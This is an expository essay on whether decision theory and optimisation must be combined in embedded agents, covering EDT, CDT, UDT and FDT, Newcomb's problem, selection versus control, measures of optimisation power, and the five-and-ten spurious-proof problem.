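# Whether decision theory and optimisation must be combined in embedded agents

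## Embedded agents, optimisation and decision theory

An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it acts on, smaller than that environment and made of the same kind of parts. Examples include people, robots, and trading programs that run on the same sort of computer as their competitors. Optimisation is any process that finds or brings about options that score high on some measure. A decision theory is a rule that assigns a value to each option an agent has, given the agent's beliefs and preferences.

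In most textbook problems, the decision theory assigns a value to each option and the optimiser picks the option with the highest value, so there is no need to ask how the two are separated. That question is harder to avoid for embedded agents, which optimise from inside the world. An embedded optimiser may need a decision theory as a separate ingredient, or it may already contain one. It is also unclear how much the choice of decision theory changes the outcomes the agent gets, and whether an agent could improve itself without a model of the world that includes the agent.

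### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain what is special about embedded agents. The paper came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of AI agents.

Alexei plays a video game. He observes it only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so the game is in effect a function that turns button presses into pixels. He can hold the entire game in his mind. If he does not know which game he is playing, he can consider all the candidates and rule them out as evidence comes in. He never needs to think about himself. Because his brain is not part of the game, no move in the game can damage or improve it, and he can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging.

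Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent dualistic (other writers say Cartesian). Their formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with what it has observed, gives more weight to environments that a short program can generate, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Because AIXI is not computable, it could never be part of any environment it considers.

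Emmy is inside the world she is trying to optimise, which creates four complications. She has no clean input and output channels. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store a complete model of it. She can reason about herself and rebuild herself. Her parts are ordinary parts of the world, which can break or start to work against one another. These complications are connected. For example, an environment much bigger than Emmy can contain a second copy of her, which would make it unclear where her own output ends.

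### Choosing the best action

The usual way to write optimisation down is a single line:

a* = argmax f(a), over all actions a in the set A

This line goes through the available actions, looks up the score f(a) of each, and returns the action with the highest score. It assumes that f is known. Alexei knows f, because f is the game and he has a copy of it in his head. He can feed in a sequence of buttons that he never presses and still get the right score.

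Emmy will take exactly one action. Which one she takes is a fact about the environment, and the environment contains no scores for the others. Before she can maximise f, she has to construct it by working out what would happen if she took each action, which requires counterfactuals about the actions she won't take. Some optimisers avoid this problem because they can try and score many candidates before one is kept, but an agent that acts only once sees the result of only one action. More self-knowledge doesn't help by itself, because an agent that can prove which of two banknotes it will take may also be able to prove absurd claims about what would happen if it took the other.

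Demski and Garrabrant argue that decision problems look easy on paper because the person who writes one down stands outside it, as Alexei does. That person has already divided the world into an agent and an environment, and can try different agents in the same environment. Making that division is most of the work, and Emmy has to make her decisions without it.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that preferences and an instruction to maximise are not enough to determine which action is best. That also requires a method of constructing counterfactuals, and they call the combination of preferences and counterfactuals an optimisation target. Two agents with the same preferences, the same beliefs about the world so far and unlimited computing power can still choose differently because they construct counterfactuals differently.

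### Four decision theories

The main decision theories share a template. To value an action a, take each possible outcome o, multiply its utility U(o) by the probability of that outcome *if* the agent does a, and add up:

value(a) = sum over outcomes o of P(o if a) × U(o)

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents the dispute as one about how to interpret the "if". It draws on the philosopher James Joyce, whose general theorem about expected utility leaves that interpretation open. In the formulas below, E[U | …] is the expected utility given whatever comes after the bar, and x is what the agent has observed.

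**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** reads the "if" as ordinary conditional probability. It picks the action with the highest

E[U | act = a, observations = x]

Richard Jeffrey set out expected utility in this form in 1965. An EDT agent chooses the action that would be the best news to hear about. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem with someone who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Given that she picks up the $1, she probably had a good reason (perhaps a stranger nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills), so the conditional expectation looks reasonably high. But if she had simply taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would have been $99 poorer.

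**Causal decision theory (CDT)** values an act by what it would cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces it to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972, proposing to replace conditional probabilities with the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I did a, then S would obtain". Allan Gibbard and William Harper elaborated the idea and made it public in 1978. A later formulation uses the do-operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It picks the action with the highest

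E[U | do(act = a), observations = x]

To evaluate do(act = a), one sets the act to a, recomputes everything causally downstream of it, and leaves everything else unchanged. Arbital's *Causal decision theories* describes this in plain terms as imagining the universe at the moment of action, changing only the physical act, and running the laws of physics forward.

**Updateless decision theory (UDT)** goes back to a post that Wei Dai published on the LessWrong forum in August 2009, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai put the question from the point of view of a program S that has received an input X and must return an output. If S returns Y on input X, then every program that calls S with that input receives Y, and so does every program that calls something logically equivalent to S. The physical universe is one more program with S somewhere inside it. Dai's S therefore picks the output whose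 consequences across all those places are best. His first version chose an output for one input at a time. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the form that chooses a whole policy, meaning a rule f that assigns an output to every input:

EU(f) = sum over histories E of M(f, E) × U(E)

Here M(f, E) is the probability of the world history E if the agent implements f. Before it looks at any input, the agent finds the policy f* with the highest expected utility, and on receiving X it returns f*(X). The theory is called "updateless" because the agent never revises its policy in response to what it sees.

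A card game from Demski and Garrabrant shows how an agent that updates on what it observes can do worse than one that follows a policy chosen in advance. Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability r that the card is high, and Alice loses r² dollars. Bob does best by being honest. If Alice draws a low card, she loses nothing by showing it, so an agent that first updates on the card and then picks the best act will show it. But Bob is good at reasoning about Alice. If she shows low cards, he can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card, which averages 50 cents a game. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents a game. The updateless policy is therefore never to show, and an updateless agent follows it even after drawing a low card.

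**Functional decision theory (FDT)**, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017, keeps the shape of the causal formula and changes what the agent imagines changing. It picks the action with the highest

E[U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

P stands for the agent's beliefs and G for a map of what depends on what. CDT alters a variable for the physical act, while FDT alters a variable for the output of the agent's decision procedure, so that everything else running or modelling the same procedure changes with it. A CDT agent conditions on its observations, whereas an FDT agent treats them as input to its procedure and alters the variable for the procedure's output on that input. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses between policies, which brings it very close to UDT. Both theories belong to a family called logical decision theory.

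Neither logical theory explains how an agent works out what would follow from each choice. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies beliefs about what follows from what. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent is given the map G, and they call the problem of working out such a map from evidence perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. If a deterministic procedure returns "left", asking what would have followed had it returned "right" is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were something other than 7336. This is less of a problem for CDT, because Pearl has an account of how to learn causal structure from data. But Soares and Fallenstein point out that even CDT has no settled method for finding the variable "my action" in a detailed description of a machine made of transistors.

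### Newcomb's problem

The four theories give the same answer for most everyday choices. The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in which they differ, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. The agent may take only box B or both boxes. A predictor has already forecast the choice and put $1,000,000 in box B if the forecast was "only B", or left it empty otherwise. The predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes.

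| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent has some probability q that box B is already full. Its act cannot cause the money to appear or vanish, so q stays the same in both calculations:

- only box B: 1,000,000q
- both boxes: 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 for every q. The comparison does not depend on the predictor's accuracy p, so a CDT agent takes both boxes even when p is 1.

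An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence about the forecast:

- only box B: 1,000,000p
- both boxes: 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

Taking one box wins when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when p exceeds 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin is enough, because the prize in box B is a thousand times the sum in box A. At p = 0.99 the comparison is $990,000 against $11,000. (The calculation needs an agent that is not already certain of its choice, since conditional probabilities are undefined for an act with probability zero.)

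FDT and UDT reach the same figures by different reasoning. The predictor has a model of the agent's decision procedure, so when an FDT agent imagines the procedure returning "only B", the prediction changes along with the act, and box B is full with probability p. A UDT agent observes nothing before choosing, so its only two policies are "take one" and "take both", and M gives the same p. Both theories recommend taking one box when p is above 0.5005.

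Whether FDT agrees with EDT depends on where the predictor's accuracy comes from. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, though smoking itself is harmless. The standard EDT agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. The FDT agent smokes, as the CDT agent does, because the lesion is not a model of anyone's decision procedure. By the same reasoning, FDT would agree with CDT if the predictor relied on a bodily marker that happens to accompany one-boxing.

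The case for taking both boxes rests on dominance, the principle that one should prefer an act that does better in every state of the world. *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), an introductory guide on LessWrong, notes that this principle is uncontroversial only when the state is independent of the act. For example, stealing a coat leaves a thief one coat better off whether or not the police charge him, but it also makes a charge more likely. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast is causally independent of the choice but statistically dependent on it, so the central question is whether dominance requires causal or statistical independence.

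Causal decision theorists know that one-boxers end up richer, but they usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some also grant that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to take one box, but hold that the act itself is still irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that one can rig a problem in favour of any rule, even "pick the option that comes first in the alphabet". They answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to the decision, not to how the agent reached it, and that calling the decision irrational assumes the point in dispute. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues that the disagreement is about the standard for judging choices. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. Schwarz thinks that when the boxes are transparent,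 the rational choice is to take both, even though most people who do so leave with $1,000.

Both sides agree that agents who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up with more money. Someone who cares only about what an agent obtains therefore doesn't need to settle which choice is rational. Causal decision theorists who concede that it is better to be disposed to take one box already have reason to build a machine with that disposition if it will face the predictor. But the payoffs don't show how often an agent will meet anything like the predictor.

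### The twin prisoner's dilemma

One way to get a predictor of an agent is to copy the agent. Two agents with the same decision procedure sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that these are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin in place of the predictor. A CDT agent defects because nothing it does can affect the other room. Its twin does the same, and each collects $1,000. EDT, UDT and FDT agents cooperate and each collect $1,000,000. The twin need not be an exact copy, because the same threshold applies with these payoffs, and it is enough that the two choices match with a probability above 0.5005.

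Newcomb-like problems hardly arise for a dualistic agent, because nothing in its environment is made of the same material as the agent. An embedded agent can always face one, and they are easy to create for software. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an AI system whose programmers know its workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. The system faces a Newcomb-like problem even though the prediction doesn't involve a perfect copy of it.

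### World models with and without the agent

A world model is an internal representation that an agent can use to predict the effects of actions. Alexei's mental copy of the game is a world model that does not include Alexei. An embedded world model includes the agent.

The difference shows up in small engineering problems as well as in puzzles about twins. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a machine that may overheat, in which some choices take more computation than others. A causal model that represents "my action" as a single indivisible point leaves out the transistors, so it cannot show that deliberating too long will overheat the processor. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, generalises the objection by saying that no causes lead into a CDT agent's decision in the model it uses at the moment of choice.

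Including the agent in its own model of the world creates problems. A complete model of the environment would have to contain a complete model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent itself and leave no room for the rest of the world. The true world is therefore not among the hypotheses an embedded agent can consider, and Demski and Garrabrant note that many of the guarantees behind Bayesian learning then fail. The model can also change what it describes. They imagine a mapmaker who has to draw the route of an unfinished road while the construction crew looks at the map and deliberately builds a different route, so no map can be accurate, however good the surveying is.

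FDT requires the agent's model to include a variable for the output of the agent's own procedure, but not a complete model of the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a program can contain such a reference to itself without circularity and without knowing the value in advance. Recognising which other parts of the world depend on that variable is harder, because a rival may run the same algorithm in a different programming language or in obfuscated form.

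### Three senses of "must"

The claim that decision theory and optimisation must be combined can mean three things, and an argument for one need not support the others.

The conceptual claim is that anything that optimises by acting already embodies some decision theory, even if nobody put it there. A proof that no system can rank its actions without implicitly assigning a value to the ones it does not take would support this claim, since the four theories differ in how they assign that value. A system that reliably steers the world towards a goal while its choices fit no single rule would count against it. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent, and if even that rock has a decision theory, the claim is too broad to be informative about optimisers.

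In the engineering sense, the claim is that designers have to choose a decision theory and build it in. One objection is that a capable system could repair its own way of deciding, but Soares and Fallenstein argue that a CDT agent free to rewrite itself would make only a partial repair, because it would see no reason to change how it handles Newcomb-like problems that began before the rewrite. If that holds for systems people can build, it supports the engineering claim. A system that came to cooperate with its copies through ordinary training, with no decision theory in its specification, would be evidence against the claim.

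The competitive sense is that agents without a good decision theory lose to agents that have one. A clear case in favour would be a blackmailer who reads the source code of trading programs and extracts money only from those whose decision rule makes them pay. The case against starts from a point Yudkowsky and Soares make themselves, that EDT, CDT and FDT return the same action when everything correlated with an agent's act is correlated because the act causes it. If an agent's world nearly always meets that condition, an agent with a worse theory loses almost nothing. The competitive claim could also hold while the engineering claim fails, if training or selection supplied a good decision theory that no designer had chosen.

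## Whether an optimisation algorithm already contains a decision theory

Whether every acting optimiser embodies a decision theory depends partly on what counts as part of the optimiser. Rob Bensinger's *Comment on decision theory* includes an account of how optimisation and decision theory divide the work, by Nate Soares, who proposed FDT with Yudkowsky. Soares treats the whole problem of AI as taking a function from actions to numbers and finding an input that makes the output large. The input is the agent's next action, and the output is how good the universe is if the agent takes it. Optimisation is the search for a high-scoring input, while decision theory settles what "if the agent takes it" means, and so determines which function the optimiser works on.

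Soares adds that the search involves logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things that follow from what one knows, such as a distant digit of pi. A programmer can specify f completely and still be unable to compute it for every action, so the agent has to estimate which actions score well.

### One search with two functions

Newcomb's problem has only two acts, so a program can search it exhaustively. The program computes f("only box B"), then f("both boxes"), and returns the act with the higher score. With $1,000 in box A and either $1,000,000 or nothing in box B, two versions of f give these results:

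| Version of f | Score for only box B | Score for both boxes | Act returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, with a 50% chance that box B is already full | $500,000 | $501,000 | Both boxes |
| Evidential, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time | $990,000 | $11,000 | Only box B |

Both rows use the same search. It checks every option and returns the true maximum, so a faster computer or a better search algorithm would not change either answer.

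The search procedure on its own therefore has no decision theory in it, but the running program does, because it needs some f to score acts, and any f includes assumptions about what would happen if the agent did something it will not do. The person who wrote f may never have thought about decision theory. For example, a robotics programmer who scores each motor command by simulating its physical effects has written something close to CDT.

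In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at MIRI and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Scott Garrabrant uses three choices to distinguish eight versions of decision theory. An agent can identify with an algorithm or with one physical object, score its options by conditional probabilities or by causal counterfactuals, and use everything it has learned or go by its prior. Demski would split the first choice into three options, since an agent may evaluate the act of one copy of itself, the same act across all its copies, or a whole policy. This brings the total to twelve.

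Garrabrant tentatively thinks that an ideal reasoner should identify with its algorithm, use conditional probabilities and go by its prior. But he thinks the result can be catastrophic when an embedded agent naively pretends to be an ideal reasoner. If he is right, Soares's division of labour is less clear-cut than it seems, because the best f for an agent would depend on how well that agent can reason. A designer could not choose f first and work on the search later.

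Some versions of f are also incomplete. FDT's version, for example, still lacks a method for working out its counterfactuals. In Newcomb's problem a human can take the 99% from the problem statement, but a program facing an unfamiliar situation would have no such number to use. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz wonders why an FDT agent has to suppose something mathematically false, when it could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a given act, which is an ordinary possibility.

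### Selection and control

The program above gets its scores by calling a function. For some optimisers this means trying the option, while others cannot try it. Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes optimisers on this basis.

Simulated annealing is his standard example of a selection process. The algorithm constructs a candidate, such as a set of weights for a neural network, measures how good it is, and then constructs another. Early on it sometimes accepts a worse candidate so that it does not get stuck. Only the final output matters, so a bad candidate wastes only the time needed to test it. Testing one candidate does not make any other candidate better or worse.

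A heat-seeking missile is a control process. It reads its sensors, adjusts its course and follows a single path. It cannot fly one path, score the result and start again. Each adjustment affects both the final result and which adjustments remain possible.

A thermostat is a simpler controller that compares the temperature with a set point and switches the heating on or off, without considering options. Demski notes that a similar device could have many sensors and no single place that stores the set point, and he regards plants as very complex thermostats. The missile may have a simple world model that tracks its target, but he suspects it steers by a formula rather than searching through possible routes.

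A chess program combines control and selection. It is a controller during a match because it cannot take back a move, but it chooses each move by generating and scoring many possible continuations, which is selection.

An annealing run needs no counterfactuals about its candidates, because any other candidate can be tested. With a controller, such as a thermostat, scoring a path it did not take means making a claim about something that never happened. A thermostat can work without anyone making such a claim, but an engineer who says that it worked well is making one, since this means that the room would otherwise have been too cold or too hot.

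A controller that contains a search is in Emmy's position and needs its own counterfactuals, which it gets from a model. Inside the model, everything works as it does in annealing, but the agent's success depends on the world outside it. Demski thinks people who mix up selection and control are confusing a map with the territory.

According to *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world*, two strong chess engines playing each other sometimes both calculate that they have a small advantage. Each engine heads for positions that its own evaluation rates highly, so the game tends to reach positions on which the evaluations disagree. Similarly, an agent's search can find a plan that works only in the agent's model. The post suggests that an agent could guard against this by including itself and its search in the model, so that it expects its most attractive plans to be overrated.

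Chess is still an easy case for counterfactuals, because the rules determine which position follows from each move and the program is not part of the game it models. No such rules exist for modelling a world that contains the agent, its copies and people trying to predict it. To score "both boxes" in such a model, its builder must decide whether the prediction changes with the act, which is the difference between the two rows of the table. Searching over acts that an agent can take only once therefore involves decision theory.

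The boundary between selection and control is blurry. Demski considers a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payout rates. He counts this as control because every pull wins or loses real money, though it resembles selection in that the gambler can try any machine at any time and no pull changes the machines. He also points out that an efficient search must choose which candidate to test next and cannot recover the processing time it spends on a bad choice. Some algorithms build a model of where the good candidates are likely to be.

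An optimiser on finite hardware therefore already makes decisions about its own computation. For most searches, the choice of decision theory makes no difference to these decisions, because the candidates are not affected by how the algorithm looks for them. Demski mentions the exception, an objective function that depends on the choices made during the search, but sets it aside.

### Measuring optimisation in bits

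Yudkowsky proposed a measure of how strongly a process optimises in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). One counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, divides by the number of possible outcomes, and takes a logarithm:

optimisation power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second-best outcome out of eight. Two of the eight outcomes are at least that good, so the fraction is 2/8 and the optimisation power is 2 bits. Achieving the best outcome would be 3 bits, and hitting a one-in-a-million target is about 20. If some outcomes are more likely than others without any optimisation, one adds up the probabilities of the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, instead of counting them.

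The formula requires a preference ordering and the probability of each outcome without optimisation. A selection process's code contains a scoring function, which gives the ordering, and defines the set of candidates. A random draw from that set is a natural baseline. People can still dispute what the resulting number of bits means. One commenter observed that climbing a single smooth hill counts as the same number of bits as finding the highest of many peaks in a space of the same size, though the second task seems harder. Yudkowsky replied that this is a question about effort, and that he was measuring only the size of the target.

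The amount of optimisation a control process exerts is open to dispute. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room within a particular one-degree band. If the room would otherwise have been equally likely to end up in any of 32 such bands, the thermostat has exerted 5 bits of optimisation. If good insulation would have kept the room within 4 of those bands anyway, it has exerted only 2. The observer has to work out what would have happened without the thermostat, and may also have to infer its target temperature.

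In Newcomb's problem, the measurement depends on the observer's decision theory. Suppose that the predictor is perfect and that the observer gives equal weight to each result the agent could have obtained. CDT holds the contents of box B fixed when it lists those results, while FDT lets them vary with the agent's choice:

| Agent and result | Possible results according to CDT | Power | Possible results according to FDT | Power |
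|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer, $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 or $1,001,000 | 0 bits | $1,000,000 or $1,000 | 1 bit |
| Two-boxer, $1,000 | $1,000 or $0 | 1 bit | $1,000,000 or $1,000 | 0 bits |

Under each theory, the agent that follows it scores the full bit and the other agent scores zero. An observer could try to stay neutral by weighting all four payoffs equally, which gives the one-boxer 1 bit and the two-boxer about 0.4. But with a perfect predictor, no agent ends up with $1,001,000 or $0, so a defender of FDT could fairly object that the baseline includes impossible results.

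This supports a weak form of the conceptual claim. Measuring how well a controller optimises requires an assumption about what else could have happened, and decision theories differ on that. But the person measuring makes this assumption, and the controller may contain nothing that corresponds to it.

### Optimising without options

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system without referring to options. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, which he calls the basin of attraction, and it keeps doing so despite disturbances.

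One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting an estimate in the direction that reduces the error. If someone overwrites the estimate with a different number while the program is running, later steps correct it and the program still arrives at the same answer. Most software would crash or return a wrong result. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualifies. A satellite does not, because a push puts it into a new orbit and it does not tend to return to the old one. A bottle cap does not qualify either, because a water molecule that gets outside the bottle does not go back in.

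The most important case for decision theory is a tree. It grows towards its full size from a seed or sapling, and can regrow after being cut down to a stump. Flint can find no part of the tree that optimises another part. The DNA is not a separate optimiser, because it is in every cell and does nothing without the rest of the cell. He compares asking which part is the optimiser to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting, and recommends replacing the concept of an optimiser with that of the optimising system as a whole.

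If a tree optimises, the conceptual claim that optimisation already contains a decision theory is false in its broadest form, because a tree assigns no values to options. Growing towards the light could be counted as implicitly ranking that direction above the others, but the same reasoning would give a decision theory to a ball that rolls downhill and make the claim as uninformative as it is for a rock with a word written on it.

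Flint's definition uses counterfactuals, since it depends on what the system would do if something disturbed it. These counterfactuals are much easier to handle than those in Newcomb's problem, because an experimenter can cut a branch off a tree and watch what happens, without ever having to ask what would have happened if the tree had chosen differently.

The conceptual claim could be restricted to a smaller class of systems. *Defining optimization* accepts that anything with an attractor is an optimiser, but calls these the boring cases and agents the more interesting ones. In Flint's example, gravity alone will not get a ball past a barrier halfway down a valley, but an intelligent robot that wants the ball at the bottom can lift it over. The valley therefore withstands many more kinds of disturbance with the robot in it. If the robot does this by comparing possible actions, it needs an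 f, and the claim holds for it.

In *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019), Joar Skalse distinguishes two meanings of the term. An optimiser in the first sense solves an optimisation problem, as a linear program solver does when it finds the best values for a set of variables under linear constraints. An optimiser in the second sense pushes its environment in a particular direction, as humans do. Skalse argues that a system can be either one without being the other. Connecting the solver's output to a robot's motors would not normally make the robot pursue anything. A simple reinforcement learning agent that stores what it has learned in a table learns to steer its environment, although in his view it runs no optimisation algorithm internally.

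The second example is weaker than the first, because many agents of this type store a table of estimated values for each action in each state and choose the action with the highest value. That is a very small search, and the table is an f that the agent has built from experience. Skalse's description better fits an agent whose table lists a single action for each state.

Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation" generalises this case. A direct optimiser computes the best response while it runs. An amortised optimiser evaluates a fixed function that it learned earlier, and never computes a maximum for any particular objective. The two are ends of a spectrum, and sophisticated systems such as humans appear to combine them. An amortised system could therefore respond consistently to Newcomb's problem even though no one could find an f in its code.

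Readers of Skalse's post questioned how firm his distinction is. One imagined encoding the dynamics of the world as a logical formula and using a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, to find actions that achieve some goal. The solver would then look like an optimiser in the second sense. The solver itself would be unchanged, and the new part would be a formula that specifies what each action leads to. The decision theory would be in that formula, as in Soares's division of labour.

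Another reader argued that the distinction is itself dualistic, because a solver is a physical object that rearranges the matter in its computer, and so every solver optimises its environment. Skalse replied by comparing two computers. One solves linear programs very quickly, and the other solves them while trying to prevent people from turning it off. The first may be the better solver, but only the second steers the world around it. His general point seems right. A solver running on physical hardware always affects the world, but it does not follow that it chooses its outputs for the sake of those effects.

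### Decision theory as a description

A decision theory might also be just an observer's summary of what a system does. Yudkowsky's post on optimisation power gives a test for when such a summary is useful. It is worth treating a system as an optimiser if knowing what it wants and how powerful it is lets an observer describe its behaviour more briefly. A coin that always lands heads fails the test, because "it always lands heads" is already as short as "it wants to land heads". The result depends on the observer. Yudkowsky says that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human from the workings of the brain, without needing to mention goals.

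Near the end of *Selection vs Control*, Demski similarly suggests that "selection" and "control" may describe types of analysis rather than types of object. One can analyse a controller from outside, by how well it performs, or from inside, by looking for beliefs, goals and plans. If the controller has no such parts, the analyst has to postulate them. Demski calls the inside view decision-theoretic, and admits that he is still somewhat confused about how decision theory applies to things in the world.

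If this is correct, the question of which decision theory a missile has will usually have no answer. CDT, EDT and FDT agree on ordinary problems, so all three describe the missile equally well. An observer could tell the theories apart only by watching how a system handles Newcomb-like problems, and even then its behaviour might fit none of them. For example, a system could take one box with one predictor and both boxes with another that works the same way and is just as accurate, for no reason that any of the theories recognises.

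Part of the disagreement comes from two uses of the term "decision theory". Philosophers generally use it for a standard of rational choice, while people who design AI systems often mean a procedure for making choices. A person can accept CDT as the standard and still build a machine that does not use it as a procedure, such as a machine that one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. Nearly every system contains a decision theory if its behaviour only has to meet some standard, but thermostats and trees do not if the system has to compute the values of its options.

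A broader objection is that people use decision theory too much, because it takes the hardest part of the problem as given. The usual formulas start from an agent's beliefs, and nobody has a good account of what a belief is in a system made of ordinary matter. Defenders reply that people can use decision theory to state what they want from an agent before trying to design it, and that this does not require Bayesian probability. Some versions of decision theory use proofs instead of probabilities, and updateless theories try to avoid Bayesian updating. This reply answers the objection to probability, but it is less helpful to an engineer who needs to know which physical states of a machine count as its beliefs.

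*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) proposes taking the disputed cases out of decision theory. It explains them by a separate consideration, something like cooperating with one's past self, and says the recommendations stay the same. Some people may find the recommendations easier to accept in this form, but a program that follows them would still need an f that gives the higher score to taking one box.

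### Why MIRI studied decision theory

Bensinger says that MIRI's researchers worked on decision theory because puzzles about counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination suggested to them that there were large gaps in the current understanding of good reasoning. He says they were not trying to give engineers the right decision theory to install in an AI system, or to make artificial general intelligence "decision-theoretic".

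Bensinger compares this with probability theory. Evolution involved no understanding of probability, yet it produced humans, who can reason about uncertain things. Engineers could perhaps also build a probabilistic reasoner without understanding probability, through enough trial and error. But they would be "flying blind", unable to tell in advance which designs were promising, predict how safe a design would be, or trace a fault to its cause. He also gives the example of rockets. Designing a rocket looks nothing like discovering the law of gravity, but it goes far better if the designers already know that law.

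Bensinger's account weakens the case for "must" in the engineering sense, because it allows that developers could build a highly capable system without choosing a decision theory, and that the finished design might contain no component that looks like one. On this account, they would lose the ability to understand and repair the system. This claim about what designers need to know could be true even if capable systems always picked up a workable f from training. It matters most if a system acquires an f that its designers would not have wanted and that the system has no reason to change, as Soares and Fallenstein argued about CDT agents and Newcomb-like problems that began before the agent rewrote itself.

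The rationale also assumes that the theory will describe the systems people build. A sceptic can point out that updateless decision theory does little to explain AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and that ordinary machine learning concepts explain it better. Older theories, including causal decision theory, game theory and probability theory, are more useful for explaining how such programs work. However, the rules of Go specify the result of every move, so AlphaGo never needed an answer to the questions about counterfactuals that MIRI was studying.

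## What proofs show about agents that reason about themselves

Unlike a Go program, an agent inside the world it reasons about has no rulebook, so it has to deduce the results of its actions from what it knows about the world and itself. Logicians can study this exactly by writing the agent and its world as short programs. An agent can know everything about a very simple world, make no logical errors, and still turn down free money.

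### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. Demski and Garrabrant express this as two programs, an agent and a universe. A() is the agent's output, and U() is the universe's output, which is also the agent's payoff.

```
U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5

A():
    spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
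        "(if A() = 5 then U() = x) and (if A() = 10 then U() = y)"
        for x and y in {0, 5, 10}
    if the search finds a proof with x > y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

Each program can refer to the other's source code, because a standard trick called quining lets a program contain a description of itself. If the search runs long enough, the agent always returns 5. This is surprising because taking $5 pays less than taking $10, so one would expect the search to find no proof in which x is greater than y, and the agent to fall back on returning 10.

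This happens partly because, in formal logic, a sentence of the form "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false. For an agent that outputs 5, the sentence "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" is therefore true.

The other ingredient is Löb's theorem, from 1955, which concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Suppose the system can prove that a proof of P would guarantee the truth of P. According to the theorem, the system can then prove P itself. With □P standing for "P is provable", this is

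□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, a system that accepts □P → P for every sentence P, and so trusts all its own proofs, can prove every sentence, including false ones. This is also why an agent has difficulty trusting a successor that reasons as it does.

Now let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
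2. A long enough search then finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5.
3. The universe therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent does not return 10, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. A proof of P would therefore make P true. Steps 1 to 4 use only the source code of the two programs, so the agent's own proof system can go through them and establish □P → P.
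6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The search finds the proof, and the agent takes the $5.

P is a true statement about this agent, and the reasoning contains no logical mistake. The agent can also prove the true sentence "if A() = 10 then U() = 10", but its program acts as soon as it finds a proof with x greater than y. The program goes wrong by treating a logical conditional as an answer to the question "what would I get if I took the $10?" The agent rejects the $10 because of a sentence that is true only because it rejects the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, or a spurious counterfactual in settings without formal proofs.

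They admit that the example is slightly rigged, because the program returns 5 when it finds a proof and 10 by default. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what the two acts pay, then take the better act. If it checked short proofs first, it would take the $10, because the genuine proof is very short in this universe. But a spurious proof can also be short, and it hardly grows as the universe becomes more complicated, while a genuine proof gets longer because it has to account for the complications. If someone replaced U() with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse, the agent would find the spurious proof first, so it is at risk in the cases where it most needs its reasoning.

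More time to think doesn't help, because a longer search produces the spurious proof. The agent can't learn from experience either, because it never takes the $10 and so never sees the payoff.

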